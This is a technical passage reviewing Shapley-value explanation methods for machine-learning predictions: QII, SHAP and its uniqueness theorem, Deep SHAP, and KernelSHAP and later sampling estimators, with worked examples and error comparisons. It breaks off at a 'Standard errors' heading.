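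Monotonicity is easier than additivity to defend to a loan applicant. But the objection about constants is weak, because stating an approval rate in per cent instead of as a fraction should multiply every influence by 100. Young's axioms also lead to the same Shapley value, so QII is additive whether or not one requires it, and preferring monotonicity changes only how the values are justified.

Datta, Sen and Zick recommend the Shapley value for some purposes and the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, for others. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. The Banzhaf index gives every subset the same weight, and since most subsets contain about half of the features, it mainly reflects what a feature adds to sets of that size. Banzhaf influences also need not add up to the influence of all features together. Datta, Sen and Zick recommend the Banzhaf index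 if large sets of features are expected to matter, and the Shapley value if small sets may matter too. If only a few inputs can change at once, they suggest averaging over sets up to that size.

The distribution of the replacement values is also a choice. To explain why person A received a different decision from person B, the QII paper suggests replacing A's values with B's instead of random ones, which gives baseline Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, credits QII with separating the question about influence from the method of estimating the answer.

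### Joint draws or separate draws

Later papers often misdescribe how QII fills in a set of randomised features. Sundararajan and Najmi write that it uses a "contrived distribution", the product of the features' separate distributions. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) and *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describe it the same way. On this reading, if age and income were both randomised, their values would come from two different people. QII would then differ from marginal Shapley values.

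The formulas in the paper of 2016 do not support this. They draw the values of a set from its joint distribution $\pi_S$, independently of the person whose inputs they replace:

$$\tilde{\pi}(x, u_S) = \pi(x)\,\pi_S(u_S).$$

The estimator also takes the values of all randomised features from a single record and averages over records. Sliwinski and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original QII paper, likewise describe QII as sampling from the empirical distribution of the data.

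Merrick and Taly's own version of the moving company allows a numerical check. Of its applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The classifier hires only men who lift well. For one of these men, the two readings give:

| Replacement values | Influence of gender | Influence of lifting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn jointly | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
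| Drawn separately | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |

QII for individuals gives marginal Shapley values, not the values in the second row, which Merrick and Taly present as its result. Half of all applicants receive a different decision from this applicant, so Datta, Sen and Zick's efficiency condition requires a total of 0.50, which only joint draws give.

The confusion may come from the original paper's phrase about drawing replacement values "independently from the priors of the given input". The two readings also give the same result when only one input is randomised. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018), which uses the average unary QII, correctly writes the altered distribution as a product of two factors, one for the randomised feature and one for all the other features together.

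### Experiments on income and arrests

Datta, Sen and Zick tested QII on two systems, neither of which was in real use. One used the adult data. The other, a stand-in for predictive policing, used a survey of young Americans born between 1980 and 1984 to train classifiers that predicted whether someone had ever been arrested.

They first trained each classifier twice, with and without gender as an input. A selection of the results:

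| Data and classifier | Correlation, gender included | Correlation, gender left out | QII, gender included | QII, gender left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Income, tree ensemble | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.149 | 0 |

The correlation between gender and the prediction hardly changes when the classifier no longer has access to gender, and in the last row it rises. So correlation cannot show whether a classifier uses an input. The zeros for QII, however, are true by definition, because those classifiers have no gender input to randomise. The table also shows that zero influence does not mean equal treatment, because predictions made without gender are just as closely related to it.

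For this problem QII has its measure of group disparity, which can identify proxies, the inputs through which a classifier treats groups differently. On the income data, randomising marital status reduced the gap between men and women by 0.09, more than randomising sex did (0.07). Randomising the "relationship" entry, which records a person's role in the household, widened it by 0.09. On the arrest data, randomising drug history widened the gap between races by 0.08. The classifier's use of drug history therefore made its predictions less unequal, even though drug history is correlated with race. (The paper plots these changes with the opposite sign from its formula for influence.)

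Datta, Sen and Zick conclude that a classifier would be fairer if it did not use the inputs that widen the gap. That does not follow from randomising those inputs in a finished classifier, because a new classifier trained without them can recover much of the lost information from the other inputs. Their own results show this for gender, where the ratio between the two groups' rates was 0.315 for the tree ensemble trained with gender and 0.302 for the one trained without it.

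In a better test, where the right answer was known, the researchers assigned people random ZIP codes and made the classifier reject every member of the protected group in a certain fraction of those ZIP codes. As this fraction grew, the measured influence of gender on the income predictions rose almost in proportion. The influence of marital status fell, as it should, because it could no longer change the decision for people the rule rejected.

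### Reports for individuals

The paper also presents Shapley values for three people with surprising predictions. Mr. X, a 23-year-old born in Vietnam, had capital gains of more than $14,000, but the classifier predicted a low income. Only 2.1% of people with capital gains above $10,000 have a low income, so he might suspect that the prediction was due to his ethnicity or country of origin, but his report lists marital status, relationship and education as the main influences. Mr. Y had even higher capital gains, worked in fishing and had only a preschool education. Occupation was the main influence on his prediction, and education mattered little. The classifier for arrests predicted that Mr. Z had been arrested, although he had no history of drug use or smoking. His report lists race, year of birth and gender as the main influences, which shows that the classifier was using race directly.

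These examples show what a report can reveal, but Datta, Sen and Zick did not test whether people understand such reports or can act on them. The report for Mr. X may also rely on outputs for impossible people. He has never married and his relationship entry is "own child", so randomising only one of these features can produce a husband who has never married. The classifier still gives an output for such a person, but the data cannot show whether that output is reasonable. Sliwinski and colleagues make the same objection with medical records, where a classifier might have to predict outcomes for pregnant men. Drawing the replacement values jointly does not prevent this, because a randomised feature can still conflict with one that keeps its value.

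### Running time and privacy

With 37,000 samples per calculation, computing one person's Shapley values took 6.9 seconds for logistic regression and 9.3 seconds for the tree ensemble. Unary measures took about a second or less. The exception was the support vector machine, which is slow to run even once and needed 2,522 seconds (42 minutes) for one person's Shapley values. Using the Banzhaf index instead made little difference for any of the classifiers.

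A transparency report uses other people's records to supply the replacement values, so it could reveal something about those people. Datta, Sen and Zick prevent this with differential privacy, a guarantee that a published number would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. The standard method adds random noise in proportion to the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the result. For the influence of an input on an individual decision, the sensitivity is one divided by the number of records. For 31,000 people this is about 0.00003, and at most twice that for a Shapley value, so the noise is negligible.

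The disparity between groups is harder to protect, because its sensitivity depends on the size of the smaller group. Datta, Sen and Zick consider a result useless if the noise exceeds 0.005. They put the probability of this at 8% for the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo, 13% for the 271 recorded as "other", and almost zero for larger groups. These figures are too low for the sensitivity they state, which is two divided by the size of the smaller group. At that sensitivity, the type of noise they use exceeds 0.005 with probability $e^{-0.0025n}$ for a group of $n$ people. That is 46% for the group of 311, 51% for the group of 271, and 7% for the 1,039 people recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. A report on disparity for groups of a few hundred people would therefore need weaker privacy protection or more data.

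## 2017: SHAP and its claim to be the only consistent method

By 2016 several methods could explain a single prediction, but it was unclear how they were related or which one to prefer. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) argued that several of them give the same kind of explanation, and that only one explanation of this kind has certain important properties. They developed the argument in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), where they named their framework SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The 2017 paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar by the time of van Batenburg's *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis on its two main theorems.

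### Six methods in one form

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right, simple enough for people to read. This explanation model $g$ takes a list $z'$ of zeros and ones, one for each feature, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. It adds up the attributions of the features that are present:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z'_i.$$

They call any method with an explanation model of this form an additive feature attribution method. A mapping $h_x$ translates the zeros and ones back into something the original model can use. A 1 always stands for the feature's value in the explained input $x$, but the meaning of a 0 depends on the method:

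| Method | What replaces an absent feature |
|---|---|
| LIME, for text | A word count of zero |
| LIME, for images | The average of the neighbouring patches |
| DeepLIFT | A reference value that the user chooses |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Zero |
| Shapley regression values | Nothing, because a separate model runs without the feature |
| Shapley sampling values and QII | Values from the data |

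LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, runs the model on altered versions of the input and fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The regression coefficients are the attributions. DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network and divides the difference between the output for $x$ and the output for a reference input among the input features. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons set to zero. Lundberg and Lee call Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2014 method "Shapley sampling values".

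Lundberg and Lee cite Lipovetsky and Conklin for Shapley regression values. Lipovetsky and Conklin divided $R^2$ among the predictors, but the formula Lundberg and Lee print compares predictions for a single input, so it is closer to the Ljubljana group's retraining method of 2009.

Any method that gives each feature one number fits the additive form, however it computes the numbers. The argument for Shapley values therefore depends on the properties that Lundberg and Lee require of those numbers.

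### Three properties and a theorem

Let $x'$ be the list of zeros and ones for the explained input itself. The three properties are:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the constant $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$ add up to the prediction, $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i x'_i$.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the explained input gets nothing, so $\phi_i = 0$ whenever $x'_i = 0$.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution does not fall.

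Local accuracy is the efficiency axiom, and consistency is Young's strong monotonicity, applied to the value functions of two models. Missingness has no counterpart in Shapley's or Young's axioms. It applies to absent features, such as a word that does not occur in the text, so it has no effect on a loan application in which every field has a value. It differs from the dummy axiom, which is about features that are present but make no difference.

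In their first theorem, Lundberg and Lee stated that, for a given mapping $h_x$, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, and this was their main argument against LIME and DeepLIFT. Young's theorem also requires symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee claimed in their supplement that symmetry follows from consistency.

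### Why symmetry is still needed

This claim is wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample is a method that gives each feature its marginal contribution in one fixed order of the features, rather than averaging its contributions over all orders.

Consider the model $f(x) = x_1 x_2 x_3$ and the input (1, 1, 1). Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The expected output is 0.001 with no features known, 0.01 once $x_1$ is known, 0.1 once $x_2$ is also known, and 1 with all three known. Adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3 therefore gives them attributions of 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9, while the Shapley value gives each feature 0.333. As the probability of a 1 approaches zero, the fixed-order attributions approach 0, 0 and 1, and the Shapley values approach 1/3 each.

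Attributions computed in a fixed order have all three properties. They add up to the difference between the prediction and $v(\emptyset)$, because each step starts where the last one ended. Absent features can be left out of the order and given zero. Consistency holds because a feature's attribution is one of its marginal contributions, so if none of those falls, the attribution cannot fall. The only flaw is that the three features get different attributions although they play the same role in the model, and the three properties allow this difference.

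Other methods also satisfy local accuracy and consistency. Aaron Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, proves that any weighted average over the orders does so, as long as the weights are fixed, non-negative and add up to 1. He argues that unequal weights can be useful. In his example, the estimated probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19 is 0.10 with no information and 0.98 after learning that the worker has no cough, has a fever and has tested positive. The fever's Shapley value is 0.07. Half of the orders in that average put the test before the temperature check, which then adds little to the estimate. In practice the test usually comes last, and averaging over only the two orders in which it does raises the fever's credit to 0.10.

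Fisher and van Batenburg trace the mistake to the same step of the proof. Lundberg and Lee swap two features and assume that the attributions swap too. That is true only if a feature's name or position doesn't affect its attribution, which is what Lundberg and Lee were trying to prove.

The theorem holds once symmetry is restored as a separate condition. It is then Young's theorem applied to the game $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$, and van Batenburg gives a full proof. He has to limit symmetry to the features present in the explained input, because otherwise it can conflict with missingness. For example, if feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent, but either would raise the output by 1 on its own, missingness would make feature 2's attribution zero. Symmetry would then make feature 1's attribution zero too, although feature 1 did raise the output. Van Batenburg also corrects the weights in the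 theorem's printed formula. In one of his examples, the printed weights give attributions that add up to 1 when the total should be 2.

So the Shapley value is the only rule with all of these properties for a given value function, but another rule may satisfy local accuracy and consistency and violate only symmetry. Most people would want symmetry in an explanation anyway, so the error weakens the claim about other methods more than it weakens the case for Shapley values.

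### The conditional expectation and its approximations

The theorem applies to any value function. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee chose the conditional expectation of the model's output given the known features. They then introduced two "optional assumptions" that make it easier to compute:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v(S) &= \mathbb{E}\left[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \right] \\
&\approx \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \right] && \text{(independent features)} \\
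&\approx f\left(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\right) && \text{(linear model)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the terms of the first section, the top line defines conditional Shapley values, the second defines marginal ones, and the third defines baseline Shapley values with the average input as the baseline. Lundberg and Lee present the second and third lines as approximations to the first, and their paper offers no way to estimate the conditional expectation without them. Kernel SHAP, the regression-based estimator the paper introduced, also relies on these approximations.

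In the bank example, the independence assumption changes the attributions because income and savings are correlated. The linearity assumption makes no further difference, because the score really is linear. For such models Lundberg and Lee give the formula $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is the feature's coefficient. (They set $\phi_0$ to the model's intercept, but it has to be the average prediction for local accuracy to hold.)

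The second assumption also matters when the model is non-linear. Suppose the bank's model outputs 1 (approve) for applicants with savings above 20 and 0 (reject) for everyone else. One of the four past applicants qualifies, so the average output is 1/4. For an applicant with savings of 40, the attribution to savings is therefore 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. But the average savings are only 15, so the model outputs 0 for the average applicant. If that applicant is the baseline, the attribution to savings is 1.

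As Sundararajan and Najmi point out, the axioms do not justify the choice of a conditional expectation. Lundberg and Lee add it as a separate requirement when they describe SHAP values as the unique measure that has the three properties "and uses conditional expectations".

### Deep SHAP

A neural network is a chain of simple operations, and the Shapley values of a single operation are often easy to compute. Deep SHAP combines them into attributions for the whole network, using DeepLIFT's method of working backwards from the output. For each operation $h$ with inputs $y_i$, it divides the Shapley value of each input by that input's difference from its average. The result is a multiplier, which plays the role of a slope:

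$$m_{y_i h} = \frac{\phi_i(h, y)}{y_i - \mathbb{E}[y_i]}.$$

If the inputs $y_i$ feed several operations $h_j$, whose results feed the output $f$, the multipliers combine by a chain rule:

$$m_{y_i f} = \sum_j m_{y_i h_j}\, m_{h_j f}, \qquad \phi_i(f, y) \approx m_{y_i f}\left(y_i - \mathbb{E}[y_i]\right).$$

Shapley values are easy to compute for linear sums, activation functions with one input, and max pooling, which passes on the largest of several inputs. For the maximum of $n$ inputs, Lundberg and Lee found an algorithm whose running time grows as $n^2$ instead of $n 2^n$.

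The attributions can depend on how a network arranges its calculation, even when the function it computes is the same. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ again, with the explained input (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). Suppose a network first computes $x_1 x_2$ and then multiplies the result by $x_3$. In the second multiplication, both inputs go from 0 to 1 and are interchangeable, so $x_3$ and the product $x_1 x_2$ each get 1/2. The rule then splits the product's share equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the final attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A network that computes $x_2 x_3$ first and then multiplies by $x_1$ gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley value applied to the whole function gives each feature 1/3 in both cases.

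This happens because the layered calculation leaves out some of the orders. The output becomes 1 only when the last of the three features arrives, so in each order the last feature gets all the credit. Each feature is last in two of the six orders. But when a network treats $x_1 x_2$ as a unit, the calculation omits the two orders in which $x_3$ arrives between $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the remaining four orders, $x_3$ is last twice and the other features are last once each.

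Lundberg and Lee tested the general approach on images of handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, they masked 20% of the image's pixels, chosen using each method's attributions, and measured the change in the network's log-odds over 20 random images. They report that a new version of DeepLIFT, with rules closer to Shapley values, did better than the original. This supports using Shapley values for single operations, but the test could not reveal the problem with grouping because it used only one network.

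The 2017 version of Deep SHAP compares the explained input with the average input, which relies on the linearity assumption described in the previous subsection. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, state that this is not correct for non-linear models. They instead run the calculation once for each of many baselines from the background data and average the results, because averaging baseline Shapley values over the data gives marginal Shapley values.

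They demonstrated the effect of the baseline using a network that classifies small colour photographs with 75.56% accuracy. For pictures of a black plane, a black horse and an ostrich, they compared a single all-black baseline with 1,000 random training images. With the all-black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit, even if it is part of the horse, because replacing it with black changes nothing. With the 1,000 baselines, dark pixels received a large share of the credit. The comparison shows that a single baseline can be misleading, although it did not include the average image that Deep SHAP had used in 2017.

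Chen and colleagues also extended the method to chains of separate models. If a bank's model uses a credit score from another company, for example, the bank can compute how much the score contributed and send that number to the company, which divides it among its own inputs. Neither has to reveal its model, provided they use the same baselines. In a simulated example, the method identified important features about as well as the best of the much slower methods.

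Using many baselines does not remove the dependence on grouping, because each calculation still goes layer by layer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two networks computing the same function may get different attributions. They recommend the method for debugging and for finding results worth investigating, but suggest that an exact method or an interpretable model may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions.

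### The user studies

Lundberg and Lee also recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to explain the outputs of two simple models. They assumed that a good explanation should agree with one given by a person who understands the model.

In the first question, 30 participants divided a sickness score of 2 between a patient's two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 if a patient has only one of these symptoms, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. The Shapley value gives 1 to each symptom because a symptom adds 5 when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second, which averages to 1.

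For the second question, 52 participants read a story about three men who earn money based on the highest score among them. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so together they earn $5. The Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and nothing. Either of the first two men could have earned $4 alone, so they split that amount equally, and the man with the highest score gets the remaining dollar.

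Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME and, for the second question, also DeepLIFT. But they show only the most common answer to each question, so it is unclear how many participants gave it.

The sickness question is also a weak test of Shapley's rule, because the two symptoms have identical roles and any symmetric method whose numbers add up to 2 must give 1 and 1. Adding the symptoms in a fixed order would give 5 and −3, which satisfies all three properties in the theorem. If people prefer 1 and 1, that is evidence for symmetry, the condition Lundberg and Lee thought they could omit. The second question is a better test, because one could instead give all $5 to the man with the best score. But it is about dividing money, and people's idea of fair pay may differ from the explanation that would best help them understand a model.

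## Estimating Shapley values from samples: KernelSHAP and its successors

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method estimates each feature's attribution separately, so the model runs for income don't help estimate the attribution for savings. Lundberg and Lee designed KernelSHAP to estimate all attributions from the same runs. They started from LIME's weighted linear regression and found weights that make its coefficients equal the Shapley values. While writing the paper, they learned that econometricians had published an equivalent result in 1988.

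### A regression on coalitions

In this regression, each data point is a coalition. The quantity to predict is its value $v(S)$, and the prediction is $v(\emptyset)$ plus the attributions of the features in $S$. KernelSHAP looks for the attributions that minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} \pi(|S|) \left( v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \right)^2, \qquad \pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)},$$

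where $\pi(s)$ is the weight of a coalition with $s$ of the $n$ features. With four features the weights are:

- one feature: $3/(4 \cdot 1 \cdot 3) = 1/4$
- two features: $3/(6 \cdot 2 \cdot 2) = 1/8$
- three features: $3/(4 \cdot 3 \cdot 1) = 1/4$

The weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions. Lundberg and Lee treat these weights as infinite, so the regression must fit both values exactly. The attributions must therefore add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

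To see why the solution is the Shapley value, compare two features $i$ and $j$. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are equal. Subtracting one from the other removes all coalitions that contain both features or neither. This leaves pairs of coalitions $T \cup \{i\}$ and $T \cup \{j\}$ that differ only in which of the two features they contain, and $\phi_i - \phi_j$ is the weighted average of

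$$v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}).$$

With four features, $T$ can be empty (weight 1/4), contain one of the other two features (1/8 for each), or contain both (1/4). Each size of $T$ therefore has the same total weight. Subtracting Shapley's formula for $j$ from his formula for $i$ gives the same average. The differences between attributions are therefore correct, and because the attributions have a fixed total, each attribution is correct too.

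We can check this on the three-player game from the first section. Replacing player 2 with player 1 changes the value by 7 − 11 = −4 without player 3 and by 21 − 23 = −2 with player 3. The average is −3, so player 1 should get 3 less than player 2. The same comparison with player 3 gives −7 and −5, so player 1 should get 6 less than player 3. The shares must add up to 25, so player 1's share is 16/3, the same as before.

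### The algorithm and its cost

The full regression still needs all $2^n$ coalition values. KernelSHAP therefore uses a sample of coalitions. For marginal Shapley values, with $m$ sampled coalitions and $B$ records of background data, a basic version works as follows:

1. Run the model on the explained input to get $v(N)$, and on all $B$ background records to get their average output, $v(\emptyset)$.
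2. Draw a coalition size $s$ between 1 and $n-1$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, then pick $s$ features at random. This draws each coalition with probability proportional to its weight $\pi(s)$.
3. Make $B$ mixed inputs, which take the features in the coalition from the explained input and all others from one of the background records. Run the model on them and average the outputs to get $v(S)$.
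4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ coalitions.
5. Fit the regression, with the attributions constrained to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Every sampled coalition counts equally, because the sampling has already taken the weights into account.

This takes $mB + B + 1$ runs of the model, or 100,101 for 1,000 coalitions and 100 background records. The regression usually takes little computation by comparison.

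In the full regression, each coalition $T \cup \{i\}$ has a counterpart $T \cup \{j\}$. A sample will lack many of these counterparts, and the regression compensates by treating feature effects as additive. If the effects are additive, the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine a unique solution. If features interact, the estimate depends on which coalitions are sampled.

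### Too few coalitions or too few records

KernelSHAP has a second source of error, because each $v(S)$ is an average over a limited number of background records. Sampling more coalitions does not reduce this error. In the bank example, the marginal attribution to income was 10, the average of 20, 20, 0 and 0 for the four past applicants. If these four people are a random sample of the bank's customers, the standard error of that average is about 5.8, so the attribution for the whole customer base could easily be 5 or 15. If the bank wants to compare the applicant with only these four people, this error does not arise.

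A user with a limited budget has to trade one error against the other. About 100,000 runs are enough for 1,000 coalitions with 100 records each, or for 10,000 coalitions with 10 records each. The second option reduces the error from sampling coalitions, but makes the error from the background data about three times as large. (Conditional Shapley values have a further source of error, the estimate of the conditional distribution.)

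One can avoid this trade-off by drawing a new record for every coalition, much as Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew an order and a replacement input together. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) developed a regression of this kind for games with random payoffs. Covert and Lee used it to explain a model's behaviour over a whole data set, where averaging over all the data for each coalition was too slow to finish. The same regression can explain a single prediction, and it needs one run of the model per coalition.

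### Bias and variance

Covert and Lee also studied whether KernelSHAP is biased. The regression solution depends on two quantities that KernelSHAP estimates from the same sample. If $z$ is the list of zeros and ones for a coalition, they are

$$A = \mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\left[z\,(v(z) - v(\emptyset))\right].$$

The matrix $A$ contains the probabilities that a sampled coalition includes a given feature or pair of features. It does not depend on the model, so it can be calculated exactly. With four features, for example, a sampled coalition includes any given feature with probability 1/2 and any given pair with probability 5/22. Covert and Lee used the exact $A$ and estimated only $b$, which gives a provably unbiased estimator.

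The version with the exact $A$ turned out to be much less accurate than the original KernelSHAP. When each version was used to explain the same prediction on census data 250 times, nearly all of the error was variance. The original had almost no bias and much lower variance. The reason is easiest to see when $v$ is additive. The random errors in the original's estimates of $A$ and $b$ then cancel, so it returns the exact attributions. Using the exact $A$ leaves the error in $b$ uncancelled.

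Strictly speaking, KernelSHAP is not unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich point out in *Shapley Values* that a sample can always contain too few different coalitions for a unique solution, so the estimator's expected value is not well defined. This matters little in practice because such samples are rare unless $m$ is very small.

### Sampling coalitions in pairs

Covert and Lee's most useful improvement is to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Statisticians call this antithetic sampling. Without pairs, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples for the same accuracy on four data sets, about nine times on average, and the unbiased version needed 90 to 17,000 times as many.

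Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if no interaction involves more than two features, paired KernelSHAP is exact once the coalitions determine a unique solution, which helps explain why pairs work so well. Suppose two features add 10 to the output when both are present and nothing otherwise, so that each has a Shapley value of 5. If a coalition contains both, its value is 10 and its complement's is 0, as the attributions predict. If it contains only one, both values are 0, while the attributions predict 5 for each. These two errors are equal and cancel in the regression. For any game without interactions among three or more features, $n-1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements are enough, so 20 features need only 38 coalitions instead of more than a million.

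When three or more features interact, evaluating coalitions in pairs can waste effort. Consider a model that outputs 1 if at least two of three features are present, and 0 otherwise. A coalition has the value 1 exactly when its complement has the value 0, so evaluating the complement adds no information. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, in large samples, estimates from a given number of pairs never have a higher variance than estimates from the same number of single coalitions. But pairs take twice as many evaluations, and in this example the extra ones do not help. Experiments suggest that such cases are unusual. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, tested pairs with a range of sample sizes on eight data sets, and pairs reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more in every setting.

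Complements also help other estimators. In *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, Okhrati and Lipani (2020) let each feature join a coalition independently with probability $q$ and average the marginal contributions over values of $q$ from 0 to 1. This gives the Shapley value because it is equivalent to letting every feature arrive at a random time. In a second version, they also evaluate each coalition's complement, which lowers the variance further.

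### Which coalitions to sample

KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights in the regression. This seems natural, but Lundberg and Lee had no proof that it is a good way to sample. Musco and Witter propose using leverage scores instead, a standard measure of how much a single data point can influence a regression. Computing them normally requires the whole data set, which here has $2^n - 2$ rows. Musco and Witter found that the leverage score of a coalition with $s$ features is simply

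$$\ell_S = \binom{n}{s}^{-1}.$$

There are $\binom{n}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$, so every size has the same total score. Leverage SHAP therefore samples all sizes equally often and adjusts the regression weights to compensate. With four features this makes little difference. With 100 features, KernelSHAP uses about 20% of its sample on coalitions with 1 or 99 features, compared with 2% for Leverage SHAP.

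Musco and Witter prove that a number of coalitions roughly proportional to $n \log n$ is enough for a regression that fits nearly as well as the full one. With probability $1-\delta$, the sum of squared errors over all coalitions is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum, if the sample size is of the order of

$$n \log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}.$$

For the attributions themselves, the guarantee depends on how additive the game is:

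$$\lVert \tilde\phi - \phi \rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\gamma\, \lVert \phi \rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the estimate and $\gamma$ measures how badly the full regression fits the coalition values. Strong interactions make $\gamma$ large and the guarantee weak, and in experiments the regression-based estimators did become less accurate as $\gamma$ rose. According to Musco and Witter, later work has proved guarantees of this type for KernelSHAP as well.

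Musco and Witter measured the error on trained tree ensembles, for which a fast algorithm gives exact Shapley values. They compared Leverage SHAP with a plain KernelSHAP and with the optimised version in the shap library, which samples coalitions in pairs and without repeats. The table gives the median error over 100 runs for five of the eight data sets, with a budget of ten coalition values per feature. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and exact attributions, divided by the squared length of the exact ones, so an error of 0.01 means that the distance is 10% of that length.

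| Data set | Plain KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in shap | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.0177 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
| Adult | 0.0412 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| Correlated | 0.0405 | 0.0085 | 0.0048 |
| NHANES | 0.0380 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 0.0876 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

Optimising KernelSHAP reduces the median error by a factor of 5 to 9 in these rows. Leverage SHAP reduces it further, by a factor of 17 on the California data but less than 2 in the last three rows. The developers ran these tests themselves, all on one type of model. The version they tested fixes the number of coalitions of each size, which their proof does not strictly cover.

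The Iris data show the benefit of not sampling the same coalition twice. Four features give only 16 coalitions, so the budget of 40 coalition values is more than enough to cover them all, and both optimised methods are exact up to rounding. Plain KernelSHAP still has an average error of 0.033, because it draws some coalitions several times and may miss others.

### Coalitions or orders

Permutation sampling also has a paired version, which uses each random order together with its reverse. If no interaction involves more than two features, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. Reversing the order swaps which of any two features comes first, so averaging over both orders splits their joint effect equally.

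Lundberg and Lee reported that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling. They tested one input on each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They ran KernelSHAP with a penalty that favours explanations with few non-zero attributions, which gave it an advantage. They also compared it with a version of permutation sampling that estimates each feature separately, which is less efficient than using each sampled order to estimate all features.

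Mayer and Wüthrich compared paired permutation sampling with paired KernelSHAP on an artificial game with 10 features. Permutation sampling had clearly smaller errors for the same number of draws. But by their count, each pair of orders requires 20 coalition values and each pair of coalitions only two, and KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of coalition values. Musco and Witter also found Leverage SHAP consistently more accurate than permutation sampling.

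Permutation sampling has an advantage over KernelSHAP that Mayer and Wüthrich call additive recovery. Suppose a model is a sum of parts that share no features, such as one part for an applicant's finances and another for her employment. In any order, a financial feature's marginal contribution depends only on the financial features that precede it, so the financial features' contributions in a single order add up to the exact total for the financial part. Mayer and Wüthrich tested this with nine features in three groups. One pair of orders gave the correct total for every group. The total for the third group was −0.795, which KernelSHAP estimated as −0.940 with 100 pairs of coalitions.

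The attributions within a group can still be far off. In another example, with five features, one pair of orders gave exact values for the two features whose part of the model had only a pairwise interaction, but it gave 1.48 instead of 0.60 for one of the other three. KernelSHAP had small errors even for the first two features, although it sampled 100 pairs of coalitions and only 30 distinct coalitions were available. Sampling each coalition once would have given exact values with less computation.

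A user may care only about which features matter most. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, show that this calls for a different kind of sampling. To rank two features correctly, one needs an accurate difference between their attributions, with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_j) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_i, \hat\phi_j).$$

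Errors that push two features' estimates in the same direction do not affect their ranking. The method therefore compares features using related coalitions, and some versions concentrate on features close to the cut-off for the top features. In the experiments, the methods that estimated all attributions most accurately were not always the best at finding the top features.

### Standard errors

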